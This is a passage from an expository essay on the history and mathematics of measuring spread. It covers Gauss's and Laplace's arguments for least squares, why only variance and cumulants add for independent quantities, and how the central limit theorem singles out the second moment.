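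Their proof also shows how the two measures differ. To bound a tail probability, one averages a curve that never falls below the step function. The curve is a parabola when the variance is known and a line with a kink at the mean when the mean deviation is known. A parabola can touch the step only at isolated points, so Cantelli's worst case has just two values. The kinked line can coincide with the step everywhere below the mean, so values there can be spread in any way that fits the mean deviation. The worst cases for the mean deviation are therefore much more varied, which weakens the complaint that only pathological distributions attain the bound.

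### What Gauss and Laplace conceded

The objection dates back to 1805, when Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares. He was fitting the orbits of comets with more equations than unknowns, so no solution could remove all the errors. Millet, in *La méthode des moindres carrés*, quotes Legendre's admission that any way of sharing out the errors is necessarily somewhat arbitrary. Legendre still thought that no principle was more general, more exact or easier to apply than minimising the sum of their squares.

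Legendre said he wanted to keep the largest errors within the narrowest possible limits, but that aim does not lead to squares. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, points out that it requires minimising the largest error, which amounts to minimising the sum of the errors raised to an extremely high even power. Legendre also advised discarding any equation whose error was too large, which would hardly have been necessary if squaring had kept the extremes under control. David notes that in 1757, almost fifty years before Legendre, the astronomer Roger Boscovich had already proposed fitting a line by minimising absolute deviations.

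Gauss first defended least squares in 1809 by assuming that the arithmetic mean is the most probable value of a quantity measured several times. Only the normal law of error is consistent with this assumption, and least squares follows from the normal law. Gauss came to dislike the assumption, and in his 1821 treatise he dropped it and took the mean square of the error as the measure of uncertainty, whatever the law of error.

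In the sixth section Gauss compared estimation to a game in which the player can only lose, and asked how large a loss to assign to an error of a given size. The question has no single answer, and Gauss acknowledged that choosing the square was a convention. Laplace had used the absolute error, and Gauss replied that this was equally arbitrary and, in David's translation, "less suited to analytic study".

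Gauss also had one substantive argument, that making a small error twice seems preferable to making an error twice as large once. With absolute errors (order 1) the two are equally bad, so the argument counts against order 1. But it does not single out squares (order 2), because every power above 1 penalises the one large error more heavily than the two small ones. According to Sheynin, Gauss called the square the simplest function of the kind, and mentioned other advantages in a notice of the treatise without naming them.

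Some later writers were not satisfied. *The Method of Least Squares*, a survey of the proofs, records the accusation that Gauss begged the question by assuming that the importance of an error grows as its square. It cites the American mathematician Mansfield Merriman's belief that only one later author, Friedrich Robert Helmert in 1872, had followed the argument. The accusation is partly unfair, because Gauss made this assumption only about errors in the final estimate. He still had to prove that the best estimate is then the one with the smallest sum of squared misfits to the observations.

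Squaring did make calculation easier. The derivative of a square is linear, so setting the derivative of a sum of squares to zero gives one linear equation for each unknown. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and its derivative depends only on the sign of the error, so minimising a sum of absolute values gives no such equations. According to the statistics magazine Significance, Laplace suggested minimising absolute deviations but offered no way to do it with several unknowns, as astronomers needed to do for orbits. Computers have removed this difficulty, as Taleb says, and with it much of the practical reason for Gauss's preference.

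### Why the two choices gave the same answer

Although Laplace measured error by its absolute size, the result was least squares all the same. Laplace, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, considers an unknown correction z and many observations, each of which gives an equation

ε = pz − α

where p and α are known numbers and ε is the error of the observation. Multiplying each equation by a weight m, adding them up and setting the combined error to zero gives the estimate z = Σmα/Σmp. The problem is to find the best weights.

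With many observations, Laplace found, the error of this estimate follows a normal curve, whatever the law of the individual errors (within limits that exclude cases such as Cauchy's). If the individual errors have standard deviation σ, that of the estimate is

σ√(Σm²)/Σmp

Laplace wanted to minimise the mean absolute error. For a normal curve, this error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the same weights minimise both. The best weights are proportional to p, which makes the estimate Σpα/Σp². This is also the value of z that minimises Σ(pz − α)², the sum of the squared errors.

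The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth remarked that under the normal law, any reasonable measure of error leads to the same conclusion. Normal curves with the same centre differ only in width, so the narrower of two has the smaller average of every increasing function of distance from that centre. A statistician who penalises errors by their fourth power will therefore choose the same estimate as one who penalises them by their absolute value.

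Edgeworth's remark is a good defence of everyone who used least squares on plentiful data with moderate errors, since the arbitrary choice did no harm, but it doesn't justify the choice. When the normal law holds, squares rank estimates no better than other measures do, and when it fails, different measures can rank the same two estimates differently. Laplace's method, unlike Gauss's, also depends on having many observations, which Sheynin counts as a serious weakness.

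### Each measure has a matching distribution

Another line of defence says that squares are natural because the normal distribution is. If errors are normal, the probability of a set of observations around a centre a is proportional to exp(−Σ(xᵢ − a)²/(2σ²)). The centre that makes the observations most probable is therefore the one that minimises the sum of squares. But the same reasoning works for the absolute value, with the double exponential curve that Laplace proposed in the 1770s:

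f(x) = (1/(2b)) · exp(−|x − a|/b)

Here b is the mean deviation, and the curve is now called the Laplace distribution. The lecture notes *Relationship between Error, Loss Function and Maximum Likelihood* show that when errors follow this distribution, the most probable fit minimises the sum of absolute errors. For a single unknown quantity, that fit is the median.

The table gives three such pairings, with the resulting centre for the five temperature changes −23, −3, −1, 7 and 20.

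| Quantity to minimise | Best centre | Value for the five numbers | Matching distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute deviations | median | −1 | Laplace |
| Sum of squared deviations | mean | 0 | normal |
| Largest deviation | midpoint of the extremes | −1.5 | flat, of unknown width |

In 1809 Gauss started from the mean, derived the normal curve from it, and used the curve to justify squaring. The same argument started from the median leads just as surely to the Laplace curve and the absolute value. In 1816 Gauss compared different powers and found that squares did best, but that comparison also assumed normal errors.

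Entropy, a quantity from information theory, does not settle whether to square the deviations. The entropy of a distribution with density f is −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, and it is larger when the distribution is less concentrated. A common principle is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that fit what is known, on the ground that it adds the least extra information. If only the mean and variance are known, this is the normal distribution.

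The normal distribution has the largest entropy for a given variance, and people sometimes offer this as a reason to regard the mean and variance as the natural summary. But the result depends on which measure of spread is fixed. Among distributions with standard deviation 1, the normal has an entropy of 1.42 and the Laplace 1.35. Among distributions with mean deviation 1, the Laplace has the largest entropy, 1.69, and the normal has 1.64. More generally, if E[g(|X − μ|)] is fixed, the density with the largest entropy (where one exists) is proportional to exp(−λg(|x − μ|)) for some constant λ.

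### More moments, or other descriptions

We can avoid choosing a single power by reporting several. There is good reason to, because the variance alone gives little information about a distribution's shape. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* shows this with a quantity that is normal with variance σ²(1 − a) half the time and σ²(1 + a) the other half. The overall variance is still σ², but the fourth moment rises from 3σ⁴ to 3(1 + a²)σ⁴.

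With a = 0.8, the probability of a deviation beyond 3σ is 1.3%, almost five times the figure for a normal distribution. The mean deviation falls from 0.80σ to 0.71σ, which is the wrong direction for anyone who wants to use it as a warning of extremes. Only the fourth moment, which rises by 64%, reflects the fatter tails.

Adding moments does not always pin down the distribution, however, even if one adds all of them. The statistician Chris Heyde published a striking example in 1963, similar to one that the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes had constructed in the 1890s. Let X be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call its density f(x), and define another density by

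f*(x) = f(x) · (1 + sin(2π ln x))

The two distributions have the same moments of every whole-number order. With y = ln x, the extra term in the n-th moment is the average of exp(ny)·sin(2πy) when y follows the standard normal curve. Multiplying the curve by exp(ny) shifts it n units to the right and rescales it. The shift does not change the sine, because sin(2πy) repeats every whole unit. The extra term is therefore a multiple of the average of sin(2πy) over a curve symmetric about zero, which is zero.

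Both distributions therefore have mean 1.65, standard deviation 2.16, and the same value for every higher moment. Yet the probability of a value between 1 and the mean is 19% for the lognormal and 31% for the altered distribution. This cannot happen with the normal distribution, or with any quantity confined to a fixed range, because in those cases the moments determine the distribution. But the lognormal is often used to model incomes and share prices.

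L-moments, which J. R. M. Hosking set out systematically in 1990, avoid this problem. They use averages of ordered samples in place of powers. The first is the mean. The second, which measures spread, is half the expected distance between two independent draws X and X′:

λ₂ = ½E|X − X′|

Higher L-moments compare the largest, middle and smallest of three or more draws. All L-moments are finite whenever the mean is, and together they determine the distribution, including Heyde's. λ₂ is 7.7 for the five temperature changes, treated as a distribution, and about 1 for Taleb's million observations.

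The variance has a very similar formula, σ² = ½E[(X − X′)²], which does not use the mean either. L-moments therefore still involve a choice of power, which is 1 instead of 2. Their advantages are that they exist for more distributions and are less sensitive to extreme values.

Quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the probability lie, don't require raising deviations to a power. They exist for every distribution, and they give tail probabilities directly, so anyone who knows them doesn't need Chebyshev's inequality. But a few quantiles can miss what matters most. In Taleb's example, the median and both quartiles are −1, so the interquartile range is zero. If the one exceptional observation is a ruinous loss, the quartiles miss it completely, while the standard deviation of 1,000 at least shows that some value lies far from the mean.

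### What would make the choice less arbitrary

A better justification would start from a problem stated without squares and show that its solution depends on the second moment. Sometimes the problem is a contract. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes a bet that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is that day's move in standard deviations. This is a simple form of variance swap. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the bet earns 2. In another they are six zeros and a 5, and it loses 18. The average absolute move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the mean deviation cannot distinguish the profit from the loss. The week's result is 7 minus the sum of squares, which is 5 in the first week and 25 in the second.

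The square is the right measure for this bettor for the same reason that the absolute error is right for the buyer who misjudges a share price. Neither case shows that one measure is right in general, because each depends on who loses money from the error and how the loss varies with its size. A general argument would have to hold for distributions other than the normal, where the choice of measure matters, and for calculations that people need whatever their losses. The most common such calculation is addition, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, which is not generally true of mean deviations.

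## Why variances add: sums, right angles and least squares

A surveyor who adds a hundred measured lengths, or an insurer who totals a year of claims, needs to know how far the total may stray from its expected value. This has to be worked out from the spread of the parts. A short rule gives the variance of the total, which is the sum of the parts' variances when the parts are independent.

### The variance of a sum

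Let X and Y be uncertain quantities with means μ and ν. The deviation of X + Y from its mean is the sum of the two deviations, (X − μ) + (Y − ν). Its square is

(X − μ)² + (Y − ν)² + 2(X − μ)(Y − ν)

and averaging each term gives

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y)

Here Var is the variance, and Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − μ)(Y − ν)] is the covariance. The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be above their means together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

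Two quantities are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Deviations from the mean average zero, so the covariance, which is the average product of the two deviations, is 0 × 0 = 0. Variances of independent quantities therefore add, and standard deviations combine as √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The total of n independent quantities with the same σ has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. If each of the surveyor's hundred measurements has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the total has a standard deviation of 10 mm, not 100, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

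When two variables are not independent, the variance of their sum also depends on their covariance. The blogger telliott99 (2009) discusses a total that is 24 hours for everyone. Hours asleep and hours awake add up to such a total. Each varies from person to person, but the variance of their sum is zero. Every extra hour asleep is one less hour awake, so if each has variance v, their covariance is −v and the formula gives v + v − 2v = 0.

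For more than two quantities, Caron and Lemardelet (2021) suggest writing all the variances and covariances in a square table and adding up every entry. For a hundred quantities, the table has 100 variances and 9,900 covariances. The correlation of a pair is its covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. If each quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 100 + 990 = 1,090. The standard deviation is then 33, instead of the 10 we would get with no correlation. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss in a small sample, and missing it here understates the spread by a factor of more than three. Portfolios have this problem when their shares fall together. If we know the standard deviations of X and Y but not their covariance, we can say only that the standard deviation of X + Y lies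 between |σ₁ − σ₂| and σ₁ + σ₂.

### Four coins

The mean deviation has no such rule even for independent quantities. Fair coins that pay +1 or −1 are enough to show it.

| Coins | Possible totals | Variance | Standard deviation | Mean deviation | Mean deviation ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, ±2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | ±1, ±3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
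| 4 | 0, ±2, ±4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The second and fourth coins add nothing to the mean deviation. Suppose the total so far is S and one more coin lands. If S is not zero, the coin is equally likely to move the total one step further from zero or one step nearer, so the average distance stays the same. If S is zero, the distance grows from 0 to 1. Each coin therefore raises the mean deviation by the probability that the total was zero before the toss, which is 1 for the first coin, 0 for the second, 1/2 for the third and 0 for the fourth. The squared distance becomes either (S + 1)² or (S − 1)², which average S² + 1 whatever S is, so every coin adds exactly 1 to the mean squared distance.

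If one fair coin pays ±10 and another, tossed independently, pays ±9, the total is ±19 or ±1 with equal probability. Its mean deviation is 10, the same as for the first coin alone, while the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 13.5.

No formula can give the mean deviation of the sum of two independent quantities from their mean deviations alone. One coin has a mean deviation of 1, and so does the total of two coins. Adding one coin to another therefore gives a mean deviation of 1, but adding one pair to another gives 1.5, even though the quantities being added have the same mean deviation in both cases.

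### Only the square adds

Perhaps some third measure adds as well as the variance does. Suppose that a measure of spread averages some function g of the deviation, and that for all independent X and Y with mean zero

E[g(X + Y)] = E[g(X)] + E[g(Y)]

Let g be continuous and even, meaning g(−x) = g(x), so that deviations above and below the mean count alike. The mean deviation uses g(x) = |x|, the variance uses g(x) = x², and there are infinitely many other candidates. Only multiples of x² make the spread of a sum of two independent coin flips equal the sum of their spreads, whatever the stakes.

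Let X be a or −a with equal probability, and let Y be b or −b. Their sum is a + b, a − b, −(a − b) or −(a + b), each with probability 1/4. Because g is even, the average of g(X + Y) is half of g(a + b) plus half of g(a − b). The value of g(X) is always g(a), and that of g(Y) is always g(b). Doubling both sides gives

g(a + b) + g(a − b) = 2g(a) + 2g(b)

Setting a = b = 0 gives g(0) = 0, and setting a = b then gives g(2b) = 4g(b). With a = nb the equation becomes

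g((n + 1)b) = 2g(nb) + 2g(b) − g((n − 1)b)

If g(nb) = n²g(b) holds for whole numbers up to n, the right-hand side is (2n² + 2 − (n − 1)²)g(b) = (n + 1)²g(b), so the rule holds for every whole number. Setting b = m/n gives n²g(m/n) = g(m) = m²g(1), so g(m/n) = (m/n)²g(1). Every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it and g is continuous, so g(x) = cx² for all x, with c = g(1).

This is a much better answer than Gauss had to the objection that squaring is arbitrary, because it derives squaring from the premise that spreads of independent quantities should add. A critic can still reject that premise, and someone who never adds quantities has no reason to accept it.

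If g need not be even, g(x) = x³ also passes the test, because the cross terms 3X²Y and 3XY² in the expansion of (X + Y)³ both average zero when X and Y are independent with mean zero. But the third central moment measures lopsidedness, not spread. It is zero for every symmetric distribution with a finite third moment, however wide, and negative for many with a long lower tail.

### Cumulants

The fourth moment fails the test, but a correction rescues it. For independent quantities with mean zero,

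E[(X + Y)⁴] = E[X⁴] + E[Y⁴] + 6σ₁²σ₂²

Expanding 3(σ₁² + σ₂²)² produces the same extra term, so the fourth moment minus 3σ⁴ does add. This difference is −2 for one coin and −8 for four.

The mean, the variance, the third central moment and this corrected fourth moment are the first four of an infinite series of additive quantities called cumulants. The Danish statistician T. N. Thiele introduced them in the late nineteenth century. They are the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on in the expansion

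ln E[e^(zX)] = κ₁z + κ₂z²/2! + κ₃z³/3! + …

Where fat tails make the average of e^(zX) infinite, the definition uses imaginary values of z, and only as many cumulants exist as there are finite moments. Cumulants add when X and Y are independent because the average of e^(z(X+Y)) is then the product of the averages of e^(zX) and e^(zY), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so these higher cumulants are useful for measuring departure from the normal shape.

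There is nothing else of this kind to find. de la Cerda (2026), in *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics*, proves that any continuous function of finitely many moments that adds for independent quantities is a combination of cumulants with fixed multipliers. Mattner (1999), in *What Are Cumulants?*, had already proved a more general theorem, which does not assume that the measure depends on moments at all. One corollary concerns distributions whose moments are all finite. On these, every measure that is continuous, additive and never negative is a constant multiple of the variance. (Continuous here means roughly that a small change in the distribution and its moments makes only a small change in the measure.)

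The corollary follows from the theorem by ruling out every cumulant except the variance. A quantity that is certain to equal a has mean a, and its other cumulants are all zero, so any measure that included the mean would be negative for some a. Each cumulant from the third onwards is positive for some yes-or-no bets and negative for others, depending on the odds. Multiplying the stakes by s multiplies the cumulant of order r by sʳ, so if a measure included any of these cumulants, the one of highest order would outweigh the rest at large enough stakes and make the measure negative for some odds.

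The conditions matter, and Mattner gives counterexamples for quantities that cannot leave a fixed interval. Half the distance between the largest and smallest possible values adds for independent quantities of this kind. For the coins it gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, just as the variance does. It isn't continuous, though, since giving a distant value a probability of one in a trillion changes the range completely and the variance hardly at all. A subtler example is, apart from a constant factor,

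ln E[e^X] + ln E[e^(−X)]

which adds for the same reason that cumulants do and is never negative. It is finite only for distributions with thin enough tails. It also has an awkward dependence on units. Doubling the size of a ±1 coin multiplies it by 3.05, whereas for very small coins doubling multiplies it by almost 4 and for very large ones by about 2. Which of two quantities has the larger spread can therefore depend on whether one measures in metres or in centimetres.

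### Right angles

The formula √(σ₁² + σ₂²) also gives the long side of a right-angled triangle, because standard deviations behave like lengths. Each uncertain quantity can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. Uncorrelated quantities are then at right angles. Placing the arrows end to end gives the arrow for the sum, and its length follows from Pythagoras's theorem. When the quantities are correlated, the triangle has no right angle, and Cook (2010) explains in *covariance and law of cosines* that the law of cosines applies instead. Standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5 if the correlation is 0, to 6.1 if it is 0.5 and to 3.6 if it is −0.5. If the correlation is 1 or −1, the arrows lie along one line and the results are 7 and 1.

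A right angle requires only zero correlation, which is weaker than independence. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. X determines X², but their covariance is zero because the cases X = 1 and X = −1 cancel. The variances of X and X² are 2/3 and 2/9, and the variance of X + X² is their sum, 8/9. The third central moments do not add. Among the cumulants, only the mean and the variance are sure to add when variables are uncorrelated but not independent, and the mean always adds.

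The equation that singled out the square also has a geometric meaning. If a and b are the sides of a parallelogram, its diagonals are a + b and a − b, and the squares of the two diagonals add up to the same total as the squares of the four sides. Standard deviations obey this law for any two quantities, because the covariance terms in Var(X + Y) and Var(X − Y) cancel. Mean deviations can break it. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, then X, Y, X + Y and X − Y all have a mean deviation of 1, so the squares of the diagonals add up to 2 and the squares of the sides to 4. The mean deviation is still a reasonable kind of length, because the mean deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the mean deviations. But it has no matching notion of angle, and so no equivalent of Pythagoras's theorem.

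### Explained and unexplained variance

The most useful right-angled triangle is one that splits a single quantity in two. Suppose Y is a person's height and X is a group to which the person belongs. Write m(X) for the mean height of the group and μ for the mean of the whole population. Then

Y − μ = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − μ)

Within any group, m(X) − μ is a fixed number and Y − m(X) averages zero, so their product averages zero. The two parts are uncorrelated, and their variances add:

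Var(Y) = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

People often call the variance within groups unexplained and the variance of the group means explained. Suppose one group contains the values 1 and 3 and another the values 5 and 11. The variances within the groups are 1 and 9, which average 5. The group means are 2 and 8, with variance 9. The four numbers together have variance 14, which is 5 + 9. The mean deviations are 2 on average within the groups and 3 between them, but the mean deviation of all four numbers is 3. By that measure, the difference between the groups would account for all the spread, even though the values within each group also differ.

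Fisher introduced the variance for this purpose. He reasoned that if the correlation between the heights of fathers and sons is 0.5, the variance among sons whose fathers are equally tall is 1 − 0.5² = 3/4 of the variance among all sons, so the father's height accounts for a quarter. The mother's height would account for another quarter if the parents' heights were unrelated. But tall people tend to marry tall people, so the parents' contributions overlap. With a correlation of 0.28 between spouses and 0.51 between parent and child, simple addition gives 51% for the two parents together, while Fisher's calculation gives 40%.

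These percentages are easy to overrate. Accounting for a quarter of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, because √0.75 is 0.87. Shares of variance add up to 100%, unlike shares of standard deviation, but they are not percentages of the spread in centimetres. They also describe differences within one population, and Fisher warned against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" that confuse the individual with the population.

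The analysis of variance, which grew out of this paper, divides the total into parts for independent causes and a residual for error, and tests each part against the residual. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) illustrates how variances add with a simulation of plant or animal breeding. Two parental lines have trait values of 1 and 2 and differ in ten genes. Their offspring are genetically identical, so all the variance among them, set at 0.025, comes from the environment. When these offspring breed with one another, the next generation also differs genetically. If the ten genes have equal effects, each copy of a gene from the taller line adds 0.05, and an individual has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each gene with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each gene then contributes a variance of 0.00125, and all ten contribute 0.0125. Adding the environmental variance gives an expected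 total of 0.0375, or 1.5 times the earlier variance. In the simulation with 1,000 individuals, the ratio was 1.48.

Real traits may not be this simple, because genes can interact and relatives share environments. Nevertheless, Charlesworth and Edwards report that modern researchers using Fisher's ideas attribute about 80% of the variance in height within a population to genetic differences.

### The mean, the median and the nearest point

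Pythagoras's theorem also explains why the mean and the variance belong together. The formula E[(X − a)²] = σ² + (μ − a)² describes a right-angled triangle with sides σ and |μ − a|. The mean is the nearest constant to X for the same reason that the shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. Predictions work the same way. If f(X) is any prediction of Y from X,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

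so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the group mean m(X). Least squares finds the nearest prediction among those of a chosen form, such as straight lines, and its errors are uncorrelated with X.

The median minimizes the average absolute error. If a candidate point moves a small step to the right, its distance from every value on its left grows by the length of the step, and its distance from every value on its right shrinks by the same amount. The average distance therefore falls as long as more than half the probability lies to the right, and it stops falling at the median. Only the number of values on each side matters, not how far away they are, which protects the median from wild observations.

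GeoMatt22, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Cross Validated, concludes that the natural centre for the mean deviation is the median. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* concedes this in a footnote, but calls the mean more informative for many of the book's purposes, including decisions. A good reason to keep the mean is that means always add, while medians do not always add. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $5 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has a median payoff of zero, but the median total payoff of ten independent tickets is $5.

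### Mount's lottery tickets

Mount (2014) replies to Taleb with a lottery example in *Use standard deviation (not mad about MAD)*, a post on the Win-Vector Blog. There are two boxes of ten $1 tickets for the same game. In the first box, nine tickets pay nothing and one pays $5. The task is to choose a single value V to predict the payoff of each ticket in the second box.

The absolute errors in the first box add up to 9|V| + |V − 5|, which is smallest at V = 0, and the best value would still be zero if the winning ticket paid a million dollars. The squared errors add up to 9V² + (V − 5)², whose derivative is 20V − 10, so the best value is $0.50. Ten tickets at $0.50 are worth $5, which is what the first box paid. Mount concludes that anyone who cares about totals should not fit models by absolute error.

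This is right about fitting, but Taleb's essay is mainly about describing spread, and Mount concedes that the mean deviation may be great for reporting. One can report that the tickets in the first box pay $0.50 on average, with a mean deviation of $0.90 from that average, and still get the total right. The objection applies when someone chooses a model by minimising absolute errors.

Getting totals right does not quite single out squared error either. Mount mentions that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, also gets them right, and it does not minimise squares. With one winner in ten tickets, it chooses the probability p that minimises −ln p − 9 ln(1 − p), which is 0.1. The square is special among losses that depend only on the error. Let h(e) be the loss from an error e, with slope h′(e). Suppose a quantity lies u above its mean with probability v/(u + v)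 and v below it with probability u/(u + v). The mean can be the best prediction only if the slopes balance:

v·h′(u) + u·h′(−v) = 0

Then h′(u)/u equals −h′(−v)/v for all positive u and v, so both must equal the same constant. The slope of h is therefore proportional to the error, and h is a multiple of e² plus a constant.

Someone using absolute errors can also require the total to be right as a separate condition. According to *The shock of the mean* (Significance, 2018), Boscovich did this when he fitted a line to measurements of the Earth's shape. He required the errors to add up to zero, then minimised the absolute deviations. For the lottery tickets, this condition alone gives V = $0.50, so there is nothing left to minimise. For a line, it fixes the total while the absolute errors determine the slope, which limits the influence of an odd measurement. Mount's objection therefore applies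 to absolute error on its own, but not to every method that uses it.

The million-dollar ticket is also a problem for squared error. Minimizing squared error gives every ticket in the second box an estimated value of $100,000, although each cost $1. The total would be right for the first box, which supplied the data, but it is almost certainly far too high for the second, the one we want to value.

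### Can another measure be converted?

Taleb answers the argument from additivity in a note in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. He objects that the usual theory assumes no other measure can be made additive by a simple transformation. Multiplying a standard deviation by 0.80 gives the mean deviation for the normal distribution, and the factor for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is 2/π, or 0.64.

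The reply is correct for normal distributions. A sum of independent normal quantities is also normal, so the ratio of mean deviation to standard deviation stays the same and the squares of the mean deviations add. For example, mean deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, and the calculation doesn't require the variance.

Outside that family, the factor changes with the number of quantities added. In the coin example it goes from 1 to 0.71, then 0.87 and 0.75. A sum of independent t-distributed quantities does not have the same t distribution, and its factor rises from 0.64 for one to 0.68 for two, 0.74 for ten and 0.78 for a hundred. Keeping the original factor for a sum of ten would understate the mean deviation by 14%. For large sums with a finite variance, the factor approaches 0.80 by the central limit theorem, so the conversion becomes accurate again.

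In the terms of *Notion of information and independent component analysis* (2020), a squared measure is subadditive if its value for a sum of independent quantities is never above the total for the parts, and superadditive if it is never below. The squared mean deviation is neither. For the sum of two coins it is 1, while the total for the parts is 2. For the sum of two of the t-distributed quantities it is 2.74, while the total for the parts is 2.43.

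No other nonzero transformation makes mean deviations add either. Suppose a function T made them add for all independent quantities. Two independent fair coins, each taking the values s and −s, have a mean deviation of s each, and so does their sum, so T(s) = T(s) + T(s) and T(s) = 0. This holds for every s, so T is zero everywhere.

Taleb's supporting example comes from option pricing. A straddle is a pair of options that pays the absolute size of a share's move, so its price corresponds to a mean deviation. The standard pricing formula, Black-Scholes, uses the variance, and traders convert from one to the other and back. The buyer does care about the mean deviation, but the formula uses the variance because it assumes that daily moves are independent, which lets it add daily variances to get the spread over a month. The conversion back works because the formula also assumes a normal distribution.

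Taleb's strongest point is that the mean deviation exists whenever the mean does, while the variance may be infinite. But no continuous measure of spread can both exist for every distribution with a finite mean and add for independent quantities. Mattner's theorem also covers this class of distributions, and the only continuous additive measures on it are multiples of the mean, which do not measure spread. If even the mean may be infinite, *Cumulants are universal homomorphisms into Hausdorff groups* (Mattner, 2004) shows that the only continuous additive measure is the one that is always zero.

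## Averages and the central limit theorem

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent quantities with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because their variances add, their total has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², so the average x̄ has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n, compared with σ for a single measurement. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many measurements.

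### The weak law of large numbers

Applying Chebyshev's inequality to x̄ gives, for any ε > 0,

P(|x̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, however small ε is. The average of enough independent observations is therefore almost certain to be close to the mean, a result called the weak law of large numbers. For σ = 1 and 10,000 observations, the probability that the average differs from the mean by 0.1 or more is at most 1%.

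*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* notes that the law holds even without a finite variance. A finite mean is enough, but the proof is then longer and does not give such a simple rate of convergence.

Correlation is a more serious obstacle. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ², which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is still about 0.32σ after a million observations, because the errors the observations share do not cancel.

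### The central limit theorem

The weak law says that the average settles down. The central limit theorem describes the small errors that remain. If the Xᵢ are independent, have the same distribution and have a finite variance, then for every z

P((X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ)/(σ√n) ≤ z) → Φ(z) as n → ∞

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. The original distribution can have almost any shape. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum of two has a triangular distribution, and the sum of three already looks almost bell-shaped.

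Abraham de Moivre found the central limit theorem for coin tosses around 1730, and Laplace extended it. According to *Independence in Mathematics* (2019), the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave the first rigorous proof for general independent quantities much later. In 1922 the Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg published the method that shows most directly why the variance matters. Probabilists now call it the "replacement trick", according to *Lindeberg's method for moderate deviations and random summation* (2017).

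### Lindeberg's replacement argument

Set μ = 0 and σ = 1. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent normal quantities that also have mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of independent normal quantities is normal, so (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/√n follows the standard normal curve exactly for every n. The plan is to turn the sum of the X's into the sum of the Z's by replacing one term at a time, and to show that the replacements together change very little. *A Short and Elementary Proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) follows the same plan.

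Consider one replacement. Let T be the sum of the other n − 1 terms, divided by √n. Let f be a smooth function whose third derivative is never larger than K in size. By Taylor's theorem,

f(T + X/√n) = f(T) + f′(T)·X/√n + f″(T)·X²/(2n) + remainder

where the remainder is at most K|X|³/(6n√n). Now average each term. X is independent of T, so the second term averages E[f′(T)]·E[X]/√n, which is zero because X has mean 0. The third averages E[f″(T)]/(2n), because X² has mean 1.

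Putting Z in place of X gives exactly the same first three terms, since Z has the same mean and variance. One replacement therefore changes the average of f by at most K(E|X|³ + E|Z|³)/(6n√n), and n replacements change it by at most

K(E|X|³ + E|Z|³)/(6√n)

which shrinks to zero. If f is a smoothed step, close to 1 below z and close to 0 above it, its average is nearly the probability of a value below z. Making the step steeper as n grows completes the proof. The argument as given needs a finite third moment, but a more careful bound on the remainder for large X removes that condition.

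A term of order p in the expansion has size about n^(−p/2), and there are n replacements, so the combined effect is about n^(1 − p/2). For p = 3 this is 1/√n and for p = 4 it is 1/n, so both vanish as n grows. For p = 2 it is 1 for every n, so the variance still matters in the limit. The first-order effect would grow like √n, but subtracting the mean removes it.

A second proof uses the average of e^(itX), where i is the square root of −1. Vershynin's *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry–Esseen Theorem* explains that this average is approximately 1 − t²/2 for small t when X has mean 0 and variance 1. For X/√n it is approximately 1 − t²/(2n). Because the terms are independent, the average for their sum is a product of n such factors, and (1 − t²/(2n))ⁿ approaches exp(−t²/2), the value for the normal distribution. The approximation uses only the mean and variance of X, so the limit doesn't depend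 on anything else about its distribution.

### An answer to the charge of arbitrariness

The central limit theorem is the strongest reason for singling out the second moment as a measure of spread. Additivity gives the variance of a total, but that alone leads only to Chebyshev's loose bounds. The theorem gives approximate probabilities for the total, and these depend on the original distribution only through its mean and variance.

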